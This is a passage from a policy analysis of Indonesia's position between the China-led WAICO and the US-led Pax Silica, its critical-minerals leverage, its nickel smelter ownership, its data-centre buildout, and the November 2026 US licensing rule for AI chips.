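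Funding is the least settled part. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and in August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo passing through Panama, worth up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had provided or the department had spent, and noted that the public listing for the Panama project gave its total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet working from public records, and it warns that the discrepancy does not prove the money is missing. Still, the Indonesian government could not yet say how much it would receive by signing.

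### What neither organisation does

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai | Non-binding declarations, coordinated by the US State Department |
| Main concern | AI governance, and capacity in developing countries | Secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and data infrastructure |
| Size | 37 members in September 2026 | 25 signatories in August 2026 |
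| Indonesia | Founding member | In talks, apparently not a signatory |

Neither organisation develops AGI. Pax Silica's members do not pool money for a training run, share a model's weights or vote on how anyone deploys it. The original declaration lists frontier models only as one of many areas where partnership would be welcome. The companies that build them can still sell to anyone American law allows. WAICO's declared aims do not include building a model.

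Pax Silica is nevertheless the more likely precursor to an allied AGI project. At least six of the nine founders that Forethought proposes have signed its declaration, five of them in San Francisco. Those governments are getting used to discussing chips and security together, and the US would probably approach them first. Indonesia's response to Pax Silica is therefore informative, even though signing the declaration would commit it to very little.

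### Has Indonesia joined Pax Silica?

Indonesia most likely has not signed Pax Silica, though the reports conflict. On 18 July, Antara News, the state news agency, wrote in *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) that Indonesia "has yet to join" and that talks were continuing. Four days later, The Jakarta Post wrote that Indonesia had joined Pax Silica "just months" before it joined WAICO. Both articles covered the same remarks by Airlangga.

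Other evidence supports Antara's account. The National's list of members at the June summit does not include Indonesia. Faye Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote in July that observers should watch whether Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand would eventually sign. In September, The Jakarta Post named only Singapore and the Philippines as signatories from the region, which seems inconsistent with its earlier report.

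The July report may have confused Pax Silica with the ART, the trade agreement Indonesia had signed in February. Airlangga encouraged the confusion by discussing the two together. He said that Indonesia "remains involved in what is called Pax Silica", which would be true of a country that was negotiating, and then referred to the digital cooperation in the ART as though it were part of the same effort. The ART contains several things Pax Silica's members want, including commitments on export controls and secure networks, but signing it did not make Indonesia a signatory of the Pax Silica declaration.

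Indonesia was not among the ten governments in San Francisco in November either. That says little, because most signatories weren't.

### Are the two organisations compatible?

Airlangga argued in Shanghai that Indonesia did not have to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. He called AI "a neutral and non-political tool" and said the two schemes "are not necessarily at odds", because WAICO is about putting AI to use while Pax Silica is about the wider digital ecosystem. He described Indonesia's approach as "multisource", citing a British-based semiconductor company that is working with Prabowo's chip development programme.

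He is right about the functions. At a Jakarta seminar in September, Ali Abdullah Wibisono, who teaches international relations at the University of Indonesia, made much the same distinction between a supply chain initiative and one that builds its members' capabilities. But Wibisono reached the opposite political conclusion and called AI an instrument of power. He thinks Washington wants to keep advanced chips and the equipment that makes them away from powers it distrusts, while Beijing wants to stop relying on foreign supplies of them.

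The two sponsors' statements are closer to Ali's view than to Airlangga's. At WAICO's launch, President Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. Five months earlier, Indonesia had promised in the ART to align with those controls. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, dismisses the ten signatories as "an exclusive small circle". Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Simanjuntak, and wants countries to rely on partnerships with the United States. In 2025, Indonesia signed a BRICS statement that strongly favours digital sovereignty.

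Despite this hostility, neither sponsor has so far barred countries from belonging to both organisations. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. This is encouraging for Indonesia but not conclusive, because Washington admitted Kazakhstan before it signed that agreement, whereas Indonesia would be applying as an existing WAICO founder. India and the Emirates belong to BRICS alongside China, which shows that Washington tolerates some shared memberships with China, but BRICS is not an AI organisation.

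### The risk to American models

Analysts who spoke to Yuniar warned that membership of WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American AI models and proprietary technology. This could happen even if WAICO's charter did not cause it. American officials could come to regard Indonesia as a place where technology leaks to China, and American companies might then become more careful about what they offered there.

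The risk is plausible, but an event in June suggests that signing Pax Silica would offer little protection against it. The US Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The National, Anthropic said that the department feared the models could fall into the wrong hands. The department gave no warning and made no exception for Pax Silica's members. Before Washington reversed the order, India, which had signed in February, asked for reassurance that this would not happen again, and some European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American models.

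A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies and promoting American technology were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". That may be true, but it is little comfort to a partner that has just lost a service it was paying for. Indonesia lost access in June like everyone else, a month before it joined WAICO. The Indonesian government could reasonably conclude from this that its access depended on decisions in Washington that membership in either organisation would do little to influence.

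If Washington did start to rank countries, the ranking could matter a good deal, because the declaration promises to "endeavor" to share technology with trusted partners. A country that helped found a Chinese-led organisation and did not sign the American text would find it harder to claim to be a trusted partner. But nobody has yet shown that a country lost access to technology because of WAICO.

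### Did joining WAICO break the trade agreement?

Yuniar reports that analysts think joining WAICO may test Article 3.3 of the ART, which requires Indonesia to notify Washington before entering certain digital trade agreements. Indonesia probably did not breach that duty.

The ART was not in force in July. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. But it would be hard to argue that joining an organisation with a general mandate, and telling Washington late or not at all, defeats the purpose of a trade deal.

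Even if the ART had been in force, WAICO would be an odd example of a digital trade agreement. Judging by what China and Indonesia have said, its founding text creates an organisation and sets its aims, but does not open markets, lower duties or regulate the movement of data between members. For the same reason, it would hardly count as a rival trade agreement under Article 5.3. If WAICO did fall under Article 3.3, Indonesia could have complied by telephoning the US embassy. It may have done so, since the two governments were discussing Pax Silica at the time.

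Later agreements made through WAICO could look much more like digital trade, for instance if members agreed on common rules for data. If China supplied computing equipment or networks to Indonesia under WAICO's name, the duty under the ART to consult the United States about risky communications suppliers would become relevant. That duty seems more likely to cause a dispute than the notice clause, at least once the treaty takes effect.

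The United States does not appear to have objected publicly to the signature in Shanghai. Airlangga told reporters the next day that Indonesia was still involved in Pax Silica, and the tariff that the United States proposed for Indonesia in November concerns excess industrial capacity, not the signature. American diplomats may have complained in private, but any complaint has had no visible effect on either side.

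### Why Jakarta signed one and delayed the other

Indonesian officials have explained why the country joined WAICO but not why it has yet to join Pax Silica. Airlangga said Indonesia wanted a direct part in governing AI and wanted the benefits to reach developing countries, and he thought being a founding member was strategically important for both. On Pax Silica, he said only that talks were going on and that the ART already provided for digital cooperation, so any further explanation of the delay is inference.

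Indonesia accepted WAICO, which is a treaty organisation, but held back from Pax Silica, whose non-binding text a minister could sign on his own authority. Legal caution therefore does not explain the choice. Indonesia probably cared more about how a text positioned it between the powers than about how firmly the text bound the government.

Simanjuntak argues that governments across the region see Pax Silica as a bet on visible alignment with Washington, and can get most of the economic benefits (investment, market access and mineral partnerships) from bilateral deals without that label. The pattern of signatures fits this explanation well. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, both helped found WAICO, and neither has signed Pax Silica. Indonesia has made the same three choices, although its government and economy are very different from theirs.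 Factors specific to Indonesia, such as Prabowo's taste for international status or the domestic unpopularity of sharing a group with Israel, may have contributed, but they can't be the main reason for a combination that Cambodia also chose.

The group's wording has become harder for Indonesia to accept. In San Francisco the ten signatories called themselves "aligned partners" in a "common cause". Later members did not have to sign that text, but it is now the clearest description of the group's purpose. Indonesia has denied being aligned with anyone since 1948, so its government would struggle to explain joining.

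Indonesia also has a commercial reason to hesitate. In the original declaration, the signatories agree to protect private investment from the "market distortions of overcapacity". The US is now using the same complaint to justify a tariff on Indonesia, whose Chinese-owned nickel plants are among the obvious targets. By signing, Indonesia would endorse the principle behind an accusation it is disputing. It might also want to withhold its signature during the tariff talks so that it can offer to sign in exchange for a lower rate, though nobody in the government has said so.

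The delay may not be Indonesia's doing either. Joining the declaration requires the agreement of its existing members, and Washington may have wanted the ART ratified first or been reluctant to admit a WAICO founder. Antara's report of continuing talks shows only that nobody had ruled out Indonesia's joining as of July.

Pax Silica has so far attracted countries with specific offers. Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, predicted in Fortune (2025) that its expansion would depend on concrete mechanisms such as financing or joint procurement. A 4,000-acre industrial zone for AI and chip manufacturing attracted the Philippines, which could not have obtained it from an ordinary trade deal. Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian governments bargaining together might ask for investment in processing minerals as well as mining them, technology transfers, and advance notice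 before Washington cuts off a partner's access to the most capable models. She doubts that they will manage to bargain together, because Indonesia and the Philippines hold most of the region's critical minerals and each can do better alone.

The Philippine zone also shows how such an offer can go wrong. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors. Indonesian governments have refused foreign bases for decades, and many Indonesians would see a high-security AI site under foreign law as another request for a base.

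## Nickel, tin and other minerals as bargaining power

In a speech in Jakarta in July 2026, Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, said the country could not compete with the United States and China in computing capacity or AI models. He said it could instead find a "choke point" of its own in minerals, as Taiwan has in chip manufacturing and the Netherlands has in the machines that print chips. He named silica sand, nickel and indium, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia seeks control over global AI supply chain through critical minerals*.

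If he is right, an AGI project would have to offer Indonesia unusually good terms. Forethought picked four of the project's founding members for their hold over the chip supply chain. But a large share of a mineral's supply does not give a country the same power if AI hardware uses little of that mineral, or if buyers can get it elsewhere before their stocks run out.

### What Indonesia mines and refines

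Most of the shares below are calculated from the US Geological Survey's estimates for 2025 in *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), *Tin* (Friedline, 2026), *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) and *Sand and Gravel (Industrial)* (Goodin, 2026). The refined nickel figure comes from the OECD's *Nickel*.

| Mineral | Share of mine output | Share of refined output | Share of reserves | Use in AI hardware or its power supply |
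|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 67% | 43% | Up to 44% | Stainless steel, some batteries, thin plating on connectors |
| Tin | 21% | Probably somewhat under 21% | Up to 23% | Solder on circuit boards |
| Copper | 3% | 1.4% | 2% | Wiring, transformers, power cables |
| Bauxite | 2% | 1% (as alumina) | 10% | Aluminium for heat sinks, racks and power lines |
| Silica sand | 0.8% | No known output of chip-grade silicon | Deposits are widespread | Raw material for silicon wafers |

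A country can withhold only the minerals it produces, but Indonesian officials like to cite reserves, which are deposits that companies could mine profitably at present. Ji, writing for the market information firm Mysteel, quotes an official who ranks Indonesia first in the world for both tin reserves and tin production. The Geological Survey also ranks Indonesia first for reserves, but it puts China ahead in production, with 71,000 tonnes to Indonesia's 61,000.

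Silica sand is the weakest of Patria's examples. The United States is the world's largest producer of industrial sand and a net exporter. The silicon in chips comes from sand, but the difficult part is purifying it and growing flawless crystals. A handful of companies outside Indonesia do that work.

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, could become more important. S&P Global puts Indonesia's 2025 alumina output at 4.3 million tonnes, nearly three times the Geological Survey's estimate, and expects 9.1 million in 2030. Even S&P's 2025 figure is only about 3% of the world total. The ore may also run short. CREA's *Indonesia's aluminium downstream* (2026) calculates that Indonesia's proven reserves of a billion tonnes would last about 12 years if all the planned refineries open.

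That leaves tin and nickel. More than half of the world's tin becomes solder (Simamora, 2026, *IEA sees firm tin outlook as Indonesia, Myanmar supply constraints persist*), and every AI server contains solder. Nickel is the only mineral on the list that Indonesia dominates, but most of it goes into stainless steel, and data centres could use backup batteries that contain no nickel.

### How long a cut-off would take to hurt

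Indonesia's ban on bauxite exports in June 2023 gives some idea of how buyers would cope with an interruption in supply. Indonesian mines cut output sharply, but the price American importers paid for bauxite barely changed. It was about $32 a ton in 2022, $31 in 2023 and 2024, and $32 in 2025. American importers buy mostly from Jamaica, however. Chinese refineries, which had been the main customers for Indonesian bauxite, bought more from Guinea.

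The copper case is closer to a real test because the disruption was unplanned. In September 2025 a flood of mud killed seven workers at Grasberg in Papua, the world's second-biggest copper mine according to Mining Weekly's *Rising copper prices help Freeport-McMoRan offset Grasberg production dip*. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Grasberg supply shock to plunge refined copper market into deficit in 2026* forecast that the world would lose 591,000 tonnes of copper by the end of 2026 and face a steep shortage of refined copper that year.

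Indonesia's output of copper concentrate fell by 32% in the first half of 2026, but Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 98kt surplus in H126* reports that the world still produced about 98,000 tonnes more refined copper than it used. Copper prices reached record highs in the months after the accident, though uncertainty over American tariffs and other factors also contributed.

A nickel cut-off would be far more serious. Indonesia mines about 217,000 tonnes a month. The world's surplus production from 2022 to September 2025 totalled roughly 640,000 tonnes, so even if all of it were still stored and usable, it would replace Indonesian supply for only three months. Steel mills would then have to switch to low-nickel grades, and mining companies would have to reopen the Australian mines they closed because of low prices. AI developers would probably be among the last to suffer. The United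 States lists its main sources of primary nickel as Canada, Norway, Australia and Brazil, not Indonesia.

The effect of losing Indonesian tin depends on who holds stocks. American dealers and users had 8,100 tonnes at the end of 2025, and Indonesia supplies about 15% of the country's refined tin imports, about 4,800 tonnes a year at the 2025 rate. Those stocks could replace those imports for about 20 months. However, companies assemble most circuit boards in Asia, where American stocks would help little, and losing a fifth of mine supply would raise the price everywhere.

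### What a doubling of the tin price would cost

How much would that matter to a company making AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models? Tin averaged $15 a pound, or about $33 a kilogram, on the London Metal Exchange in 2025. Suppose one accelerator, together with its share of the server's circuit boards, contains 100 grams of tin and sells for $30,000. Neither of these two figures comes from a manufacturer, but they are good enough for a rough calculation.

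The tin in that accelerator costs $3.31. Doubling the price of tin would raise the maker's costs by the same amount, about 0.01% of the selling price. If the accelerator contained a full kilogram of tin instead of 100 grams, the increase would still be only 0.1%. At 100 grams, tin would have to cost about 90 times as much as in 2025 to add 1% to the accelerator's price.

Simamora reports that the price of tin nearly doubled between January 2024 and early 2026, partly because of mining permit problems and a crackdown on illegal mining in Indonesia. Spending on AI hardware grew enormously over the same period.

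A tin shortage can hurt more than a price rise, because nobody can ship a server without solder. But a shortage would also raise the price, and the makers of other products that use tin, such as food cans, chemicals and bronze, would stop buying long before an AI company did. An AGI project could also stockpile tin in advance, since on the same assumptions the tin for ten million accelerators would weigh 1,000 tonnes and cost $33 million.

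Copper is a larger part of the cost of power equipment. The International Energy Agency estimates in the *Executive summary* of its 2026 minerals outlook that copper accounts for 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so a doubling of the copper price would make them roughly that much more expensive, which data centre developers would notice. But Indonesia mines 3% of the world's copper, too little to double the price by itself.

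### The ban on nickel ore exports

Indonesia has already used its dominance in nickel once, to attract factories. It banned exports of raw ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and reimposed it in January 2020. The ban, the best-known example of Indonesia's downstreaming policy, was meant to make companies smelt the ore in Indonesia, which would bring jobs, technology and more valuable exports.

The policy worked, at least by the measures the government chose. Indonesia's nickel exports rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to about $30 billion in 2022, according to officials, mostly because the country was now selling metal and stainless steel. The industrial park at Morowali, on Sulawesi, employs more than 80,000 people. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) lists nickel among the minerals for which the leading country supplied almost all of the recent growth in refining.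 The export figures overstate the policy's benefit to Indonesia, because they count the full value of the metal, including imported machinery and profits that go to foreign owners.

The European Union, whose steelmakers wanted Indonesia's nickel ore, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019 about the ban on exporting it. A panel ruled in November 2022 that the ban and the domestic processing requirement broke trade rules. Indonesia appealed the next month and has kept the ban in force. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so the appeal will not be heard unless members revive that body.

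Both sides have now used this loophole. The EU imposed anti-dumping duties of up to 20.2% on Indonesian stainless steel in 2021 and later added anti-subsidy duties of up to 21.4%, according to The Star's *Power struggle over nickel and palm oil* (2025). Indonesia challenged the duties and won. In November 2025 the EU appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which still had no judges to hear the case.

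Indonesia and the EU could settle both cases through a substitute appeals system that 58 WTO members have joined. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU complains that Indonesia has not accepted its repeated invitations to join or to agree to a similar bilateral arrangement. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia rebuffs EU WTO dispute workaround amid appellate void* (2025) confirms that Indonesian officials are reluctant. *Between Reform and Paralysis* (2025), from ERIA, a Jakarta research institute that works with ASEAN, argues that joining would protect Indonesia's exporters. Joining would also expose the nickel ban to a final ruling, which is presumably why the government has stayed out.

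Indonesia has left a favourable ruling on steel unenforced rather than risk losing its nickel policy. So if an AGI project's treaty sent disputes to binding arbitration, Indonesia might well ask to exempt minerals, or anything else it considered a matter of industrial strategy.

### The costs near the smelters

Most Indonesian nickel comes from laterite ores, which take a lot of energy to process, and the smelters get much of that energy from coal. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research organisation that traces company ownership, cites reports that developers cleared more than 8,700 hectares of land for the Morowali park. Deforestation from this and other projects has caused severe flooding nearby. Waste from coal plants elsewhere in the industry polluted fishponds that local people depended on.

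Nickel processing is also dangerous. C4ADS counts over 90 reported deaths at Indonesian nickel processing plants between 2015 and 2023, including 21 in a single fire at a Morowali plant in December 2023. In 2024 the US Department of Labor added Indonesian nickel to its list of goods produced with forced labour. Using Indonesian nickel would make it harder for a member of an AGI project to claim that its supply chains are clean and ethical.

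Aluminium may repeat the pattern. CREA, which studies air pollution, describes a boom in coal plants built to serve the new smelters, like the one that came with nickel. Indonesians living near these sites would bear some of the harm from any mineral deal their government struck, whatever it got in return.

### Who owns the smelters

Most of the companies that responded to the ban were Chinese. Tsingshan, the world's largest stainless steel producer, had been investing in Indonesian ore since at least 2009, and Jiangsu Delong followed in 2015. C4ADS reports that Chinese state banks lent more than $570 million for one of Tsingshan's steel plants and an initial $1.22 billion for the Morowali park.

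C4ADS traced the ownership of 19 refineries that held over 90% of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity in 2023, weighting each owner's stake by the refinery's share of capacity. On paper, 33 companies owned the refineries. One level up, Chinese owners controlled 61% of this capacity and Indonesian owners 13%. When C4ADS traced ownership through shell companies to the ultimate owners, the Chinese share rose above 75%.

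Mongabay's *US security think tank warns of China's grip over Indonesian nickel industry* (2025) notes that C4ADS receives US government funding, but others have reached similar figures. Breakthrough Energy's *Nickel illustrates China conundrum on critical minerals* cites an IEA estimate that Chinese companies accounted for more than 80% of the nickel refined in Indonesia and 40% of the nickel mined there. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland institute, still put the Chinese share of refining capacity at 75% in August.

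According to C4ADS, Tsingshan and Delong hold considerable stakes in refineries that account for over 70% of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity. Reuters' *Chinese firms control around 75% of Indonesian nickel capacity, report finds* (2025) overstates this by attributing all of that capacity to the two companies, whose own share is smaller.

The Indonesian government still has considerable power over these plants. It decides how much ore companies may mine, it can tax or ban exports, and the plants can't be moved. It would find it much harder to redirect their output to an allied AI project. The plants run on Chinese equipment, and many send their metal to Chinese steelmakers and battery companies that belong to the same corporate groups as the plants or have supply contracts with them. The government would need to buy out the plants' owners or find other customers who could use the same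 half-processed products.

If Indonesia withheld nickel to get better terms from the AGI project, it would first hurt the Chinese companies that have invested in Indonesia and their customers in China, and then tens of thousands of Indonesian workers. The founders would know this and would probably not take the threat very seriously.

Chinese ownership of Indonesia's nickel industry has begun to fall, but slowly. Reuters reported that Prabowo had set up a task force to develop mineral processing with domestic money, and that Tsingshan had sold 30% of one smelter to the state miner Aneka Tambang. An Indonesian official said Chinese firms were also seeking Indonesian and South Korean partners to reduce the Chinese stake and make their nickel easier to sell in the United States. New shareholders might satisfy American ownership rules without changing where the technology comes from or who buys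 the metal.

Indonesia has firmer control over its tin than its nickel, and the state company Timah is the leading tin producer. But USGS's *Tin* (2025) records that in September 2024 a leading Chinese state-owned producer and a leading Indonesian one agreed to cooperate in everything from mining to finished products. China already refines about half of the world's tin.

### Is there an Indonesian choke point?

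China's restrictions on rare earths are an example of real leverage over minerals. In April 2025 China began to control exports of seven rare earths, and some carmakers elsewhere had to slow or stop production. The quantities were tiny and the metals were cheap relative to a car, just as tin is cheap relative to an accelerator. Unlike with tin, however, one country, China, refines more than 90% of the world's supply, so the carmakers could not buy rare earths elsewhere at a reasonable price.

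The IEA ranks minerals for high-tech and defence uses by how concentrated their supply is, how easily buyers can replace them and how important they are. Gallium, magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, germanium, tellurium and cobalt come near the top, but nickel, tin, copper and silicon do not.

Patria's third example, indium, could matter because optical connections between AI chips use small amounts of it. However, Indonesia is not a significant source. Patria described indium as a by-product of nickel processing, but producers get most of it from zinc.

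Cobalt and gallium are better candidates for bargaining power. Indonesia is the second-largest producer of cobalt, though a long way behind the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose export quotas have made other supplies more valuable. But Indonesia's cobalt comes from the same Chinese-built plants as its battery nickel, and batteries use far more cobalt than chips do. Gallium is more interesting because refineries can recover it while turning bauxite into alumina, so Indonesia's new refineries could in principle reduce a dependence on Chinese gallium that worries Washington. They would need extra equipment and expertise, and many of them also have Chinese investors.

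Patria recognizes that having minerals is different from making things from them. He told the Jakarta audience about visiting a semiconductor factory on the island of Batam, near Singapore. He asked a worker whether the fine gold wire that connects the chips was Indonesian, and learned that it came from Japan. He then asked which parts were made in Indonesia and was told that none were.

Bulk metals therefore seem to give Indonesia little leverage over chips, but they could still be useful in a negotiation. The governments founding an AGI project would also have other interests. Japan, South Korea and Germany make steel, cars and batteries, and would like a supply of nickel that does not depend on Chinese companies. The United States wanted access to minerals badly enough to write it into the ART. Indonesia could offer long-term supply or shares in smelters as part of a larger bargain that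 included the AI project.

Indonesia might also offer minerals as payment, since Forethought would let later members contribute goods instead of money. All the tin Indonesia mined in 2025 was worth about $2 billion at the average London price, a fifth of the $10 billion that a seat on the project's board would cost on Forethought's assumptions. About a quarter of a year's nickel output would be worth the full $10 billion. But private companies own most of that nickel, and the project would have to find a buyer for it.

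### The ASEAN declaration and other partners

Indonesia would have more bargaining power if it acted with its neighbours. It and the Philippines together mine about 74% of the world's nickel.FIve Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Myanmar, Vietnam, Malaysia and Laos) mine 31% of the world's tin. In 2022 Bahlil Lahadalia, then investment minister, proposed a group of nickel producers modelled on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, but the group was never formed.

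In Manila on 15 November 2026, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on critical minerals. According to Antara News' *ASEAN agrees to develop sustainable critical minerals hub* (2026), it aims to make the region a centre for processing as well as mining, expand trade and investment between members, share geological data, and attract technology from outside partners. Indonesia has wanted much the same since its first ore ban. But cooperation is voluntary, and the declaration recognises each member's sovereign rights over its resources. It sets no common price or export quota, and members would be free to accept a better offer from Washington or Beijing.

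Indonesia has meanwhile dealt with other buyers one at a time. It signed a memorandum on critical minerals with Britain in 2024. When Prabowo visited India in January 2025, the two governments named nickel and bauxite as areas for possible cooperation. Indonesia's economic partnership agreement with Japan, in force since 2008, has a chapter on energy and mineral resources. None of these arrangements commits the partner to build a smelter.

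In 2022 the Japanese company Sumitomo Metal Mining dropped out of a planned battery nickel plant at Pomalaa on Sulawesi. Within days Vale, the Brazilian company whose local subsidiary was developing the project, signed an agreement with the Chinese firm Huayou. Ford joined them the following year, so an American carmaker got its Indonesian nickel through a Chinese partner. If allied governments want to use minerals to draw Indonesia towards their AI project, they will probably have to finance plants that their own companies have so far considered too risky.

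Indonesia can already sell minerals to Pax Silica members such as Britain, India and Japan without signing the group's declaration. It also doesn't need to join an AGI project to find buyers.

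## Data centres and US chip licences

Indonesia has little power to withhold metals from AI developers, but its data centres depend on US approval for advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to send these chips to Indonesia and four other countries. The rule shows how far Washington trusts Indonesia with AI hardware, and it took effect as investors were putting billions of dollars into data centres there.

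### Jakarta and Batam beside Johor and Singapore

A data centre's capacity is the electrical power it can supply to its computers, measured in megawatts. Most of Indonesia's data centres are in and around Jakarta, which had a few hundred megawatts in operation by the mid-2020s, mainly serving Indonesian banks, shops and phone users. Batam, an island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, had much less, but developers plan large sites there.

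Singapore had about 1,400 MW of data centre capacity in 2024, but it is short of land and power, and it approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway. Johor's capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred in 2025, and developers plan thousands more. The Indonesian island of Batam is almost as close to Singapore, but Johor attracted the customers first.

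Indonesia can offer a lot of electricity, though not much of it is clean. Java's grid runs mostly on coal, and for years the state electricity company could generate more electricity than it could sell. Batam has its own grid, which burns mainly gas, as Singapore's does. A technology company that has promised to cut its emissions would probably hesitate more to build on Java than on Batam.

Investment in "other services", a government category that consists largely of data centres, reached Rp 195.7 trillion ($10.7 billion) between January and September 2026, or 12.7% of all investment in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres around Jakarta. The telecommunications company Indosat is a partner in BDx Indonesia, which agreed to buy sites in Jakarta, Batam, Surabaya and other cities, according to Digitalisation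 World's *Landmark data centre deal*. Ten of the sites are connected to undersea cables.

Zankore is the venture most exposed to American chip policy. Indosat launched it in August 2026 with Ooredoo of Qatar, the chip designer Nvidia and the network equipment maker Nokia. Ooredoo is committing about $800 million for a 49% stake, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ooredoo invests in Zankore* (2026). TelecomTV's *Zankore expands Southeast Asia’s AI compute infrastructure with NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the venture aims to reach 1,000 MW across Southeast Asia, starting with about 200 MW in the first half of 2027. It will rent space for the first stage from several data centre companies across Indonesia, according to Fortune (2026).

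A month after the launch, Zankore secured a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* points out that the first 100 MW did not yet exist.

Zankore's 200-megawatt first stage would be large enough to matter to an AGI project. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses about 2 kilowatts, the site would run roughly 100,000 chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 130 days to reach 10^27 operations, the threshold above which Forethought's treaty would require approval.

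No Indonesian developer is likely to try this, and a single training run is harder to spread over several sites. But a foreign customer might want to try it. A promise to stay below the threshold could then cost Indonesia's data centres a large contract in a year or two.

### Local-language models and the Arm programme

Indonesian AI developers work on a far smaller scale. The draft national AI roadmap, which the communications ministry published in August 2025, is mostly a plan for using and adapting AI. It sets a target of training 100,000 people a year in AI skills and proposes a sovereign AI fund under Danantara, the sovereign wealth fund.

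The best-known local models are the Sahabat-AI family, which Indosat and the Indonesian technology company GoTo launched in 2024. They work in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. Their developers took open-weight models from Meta and Google and trained them further on local text.

This kind of training needs comparatively little compute. A common estimate of the number of operations required is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text). By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 billion more tokens would take about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than one 20,000th of Forethought's threshold.

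Gordon (2026), in *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*, asks whether Indosat can make a business case for sovereignty. The question seems fair, since the leading American models already handle Indonesian well. Sahabat-AI is a local model, but it also depends on foreign ones. If American companies stopped publishing their models' weights, its developers would have to start from a Chinese model or an old one.

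Indonesia's chip programme is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the government signed a framework agreement with Arm, the British company whose designs most mobile phones use. The government has set aside an initial $125 million to train 15,000 engineers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Navigating Among Giants*. That is about $8,300 per engineer, enough for a course but not for years of practice on real chips. Danantara would own some of the resulting designs and license them to other companies.

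The government chose chip design because a factory like Taiwan's best would cost tens of billions of dollars and take decades to master. A joint venture with American investors plans to invest $4.89 billion in a chip hub on Galang, near Batam. Neither project will supply Indonesian data centres with AI chips soon.

The November rule could also hold back the design programme. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. If the designer is in Indonesia, the factory can no longer rebut that presumption in some of the ways it could before, and BIS generally must have approved the designer. New Indonesian designers would probably begin with simpler chips for cars and appliances, which the rule does not affect.

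### What the November 2026 rule requires

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into effect before inviting comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The rule covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. It applies even to chips made in Taiwan and sold by companies outside the United States, because those chips depend on American technology.

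The US restrictions on AI chip sales abroad have two main parts, one about where the chips go and the other about who uses them. Under the first, companies need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips going elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

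Buyers and users with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports that identify the companies involved, the destination, the product and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). Microsoft could therefore keep installing new chips in its data centres near Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company in the same area would need one.

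The second part applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

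A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 16,000. So the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same number. Those 750 chips use about a megawatt. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than two years to match Belfield's figure for the compute used to train GPT-4. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough compute for small models, but not for a competitive large one.

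The newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold, a third of one per cent of what Zankore's first stage might hold. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as one system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several of them.

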